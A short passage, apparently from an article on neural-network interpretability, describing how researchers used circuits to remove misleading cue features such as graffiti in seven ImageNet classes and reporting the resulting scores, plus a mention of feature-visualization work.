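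The researchers also used circuits to correct errors. They took seven ImageNet classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to misleading cues and examined the circuit for one photograph from each. For "freight car", a graffiti feature contributed to the classification along with features for containers and wheels. The researchers removed the misleading features and scored how well the network distinguished the real objects from photographs that contained only the cue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training photographs of a class scored 0.917. The experiment shows that circuits can help remove known errors, but because the cues had already been identified, it did not test how often circuits would reveal new ones.

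Other researchers still synthesize images for the features of recent networks, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2026 with EnergyDPS. They explained features one at a time and did not trace the connections between them.
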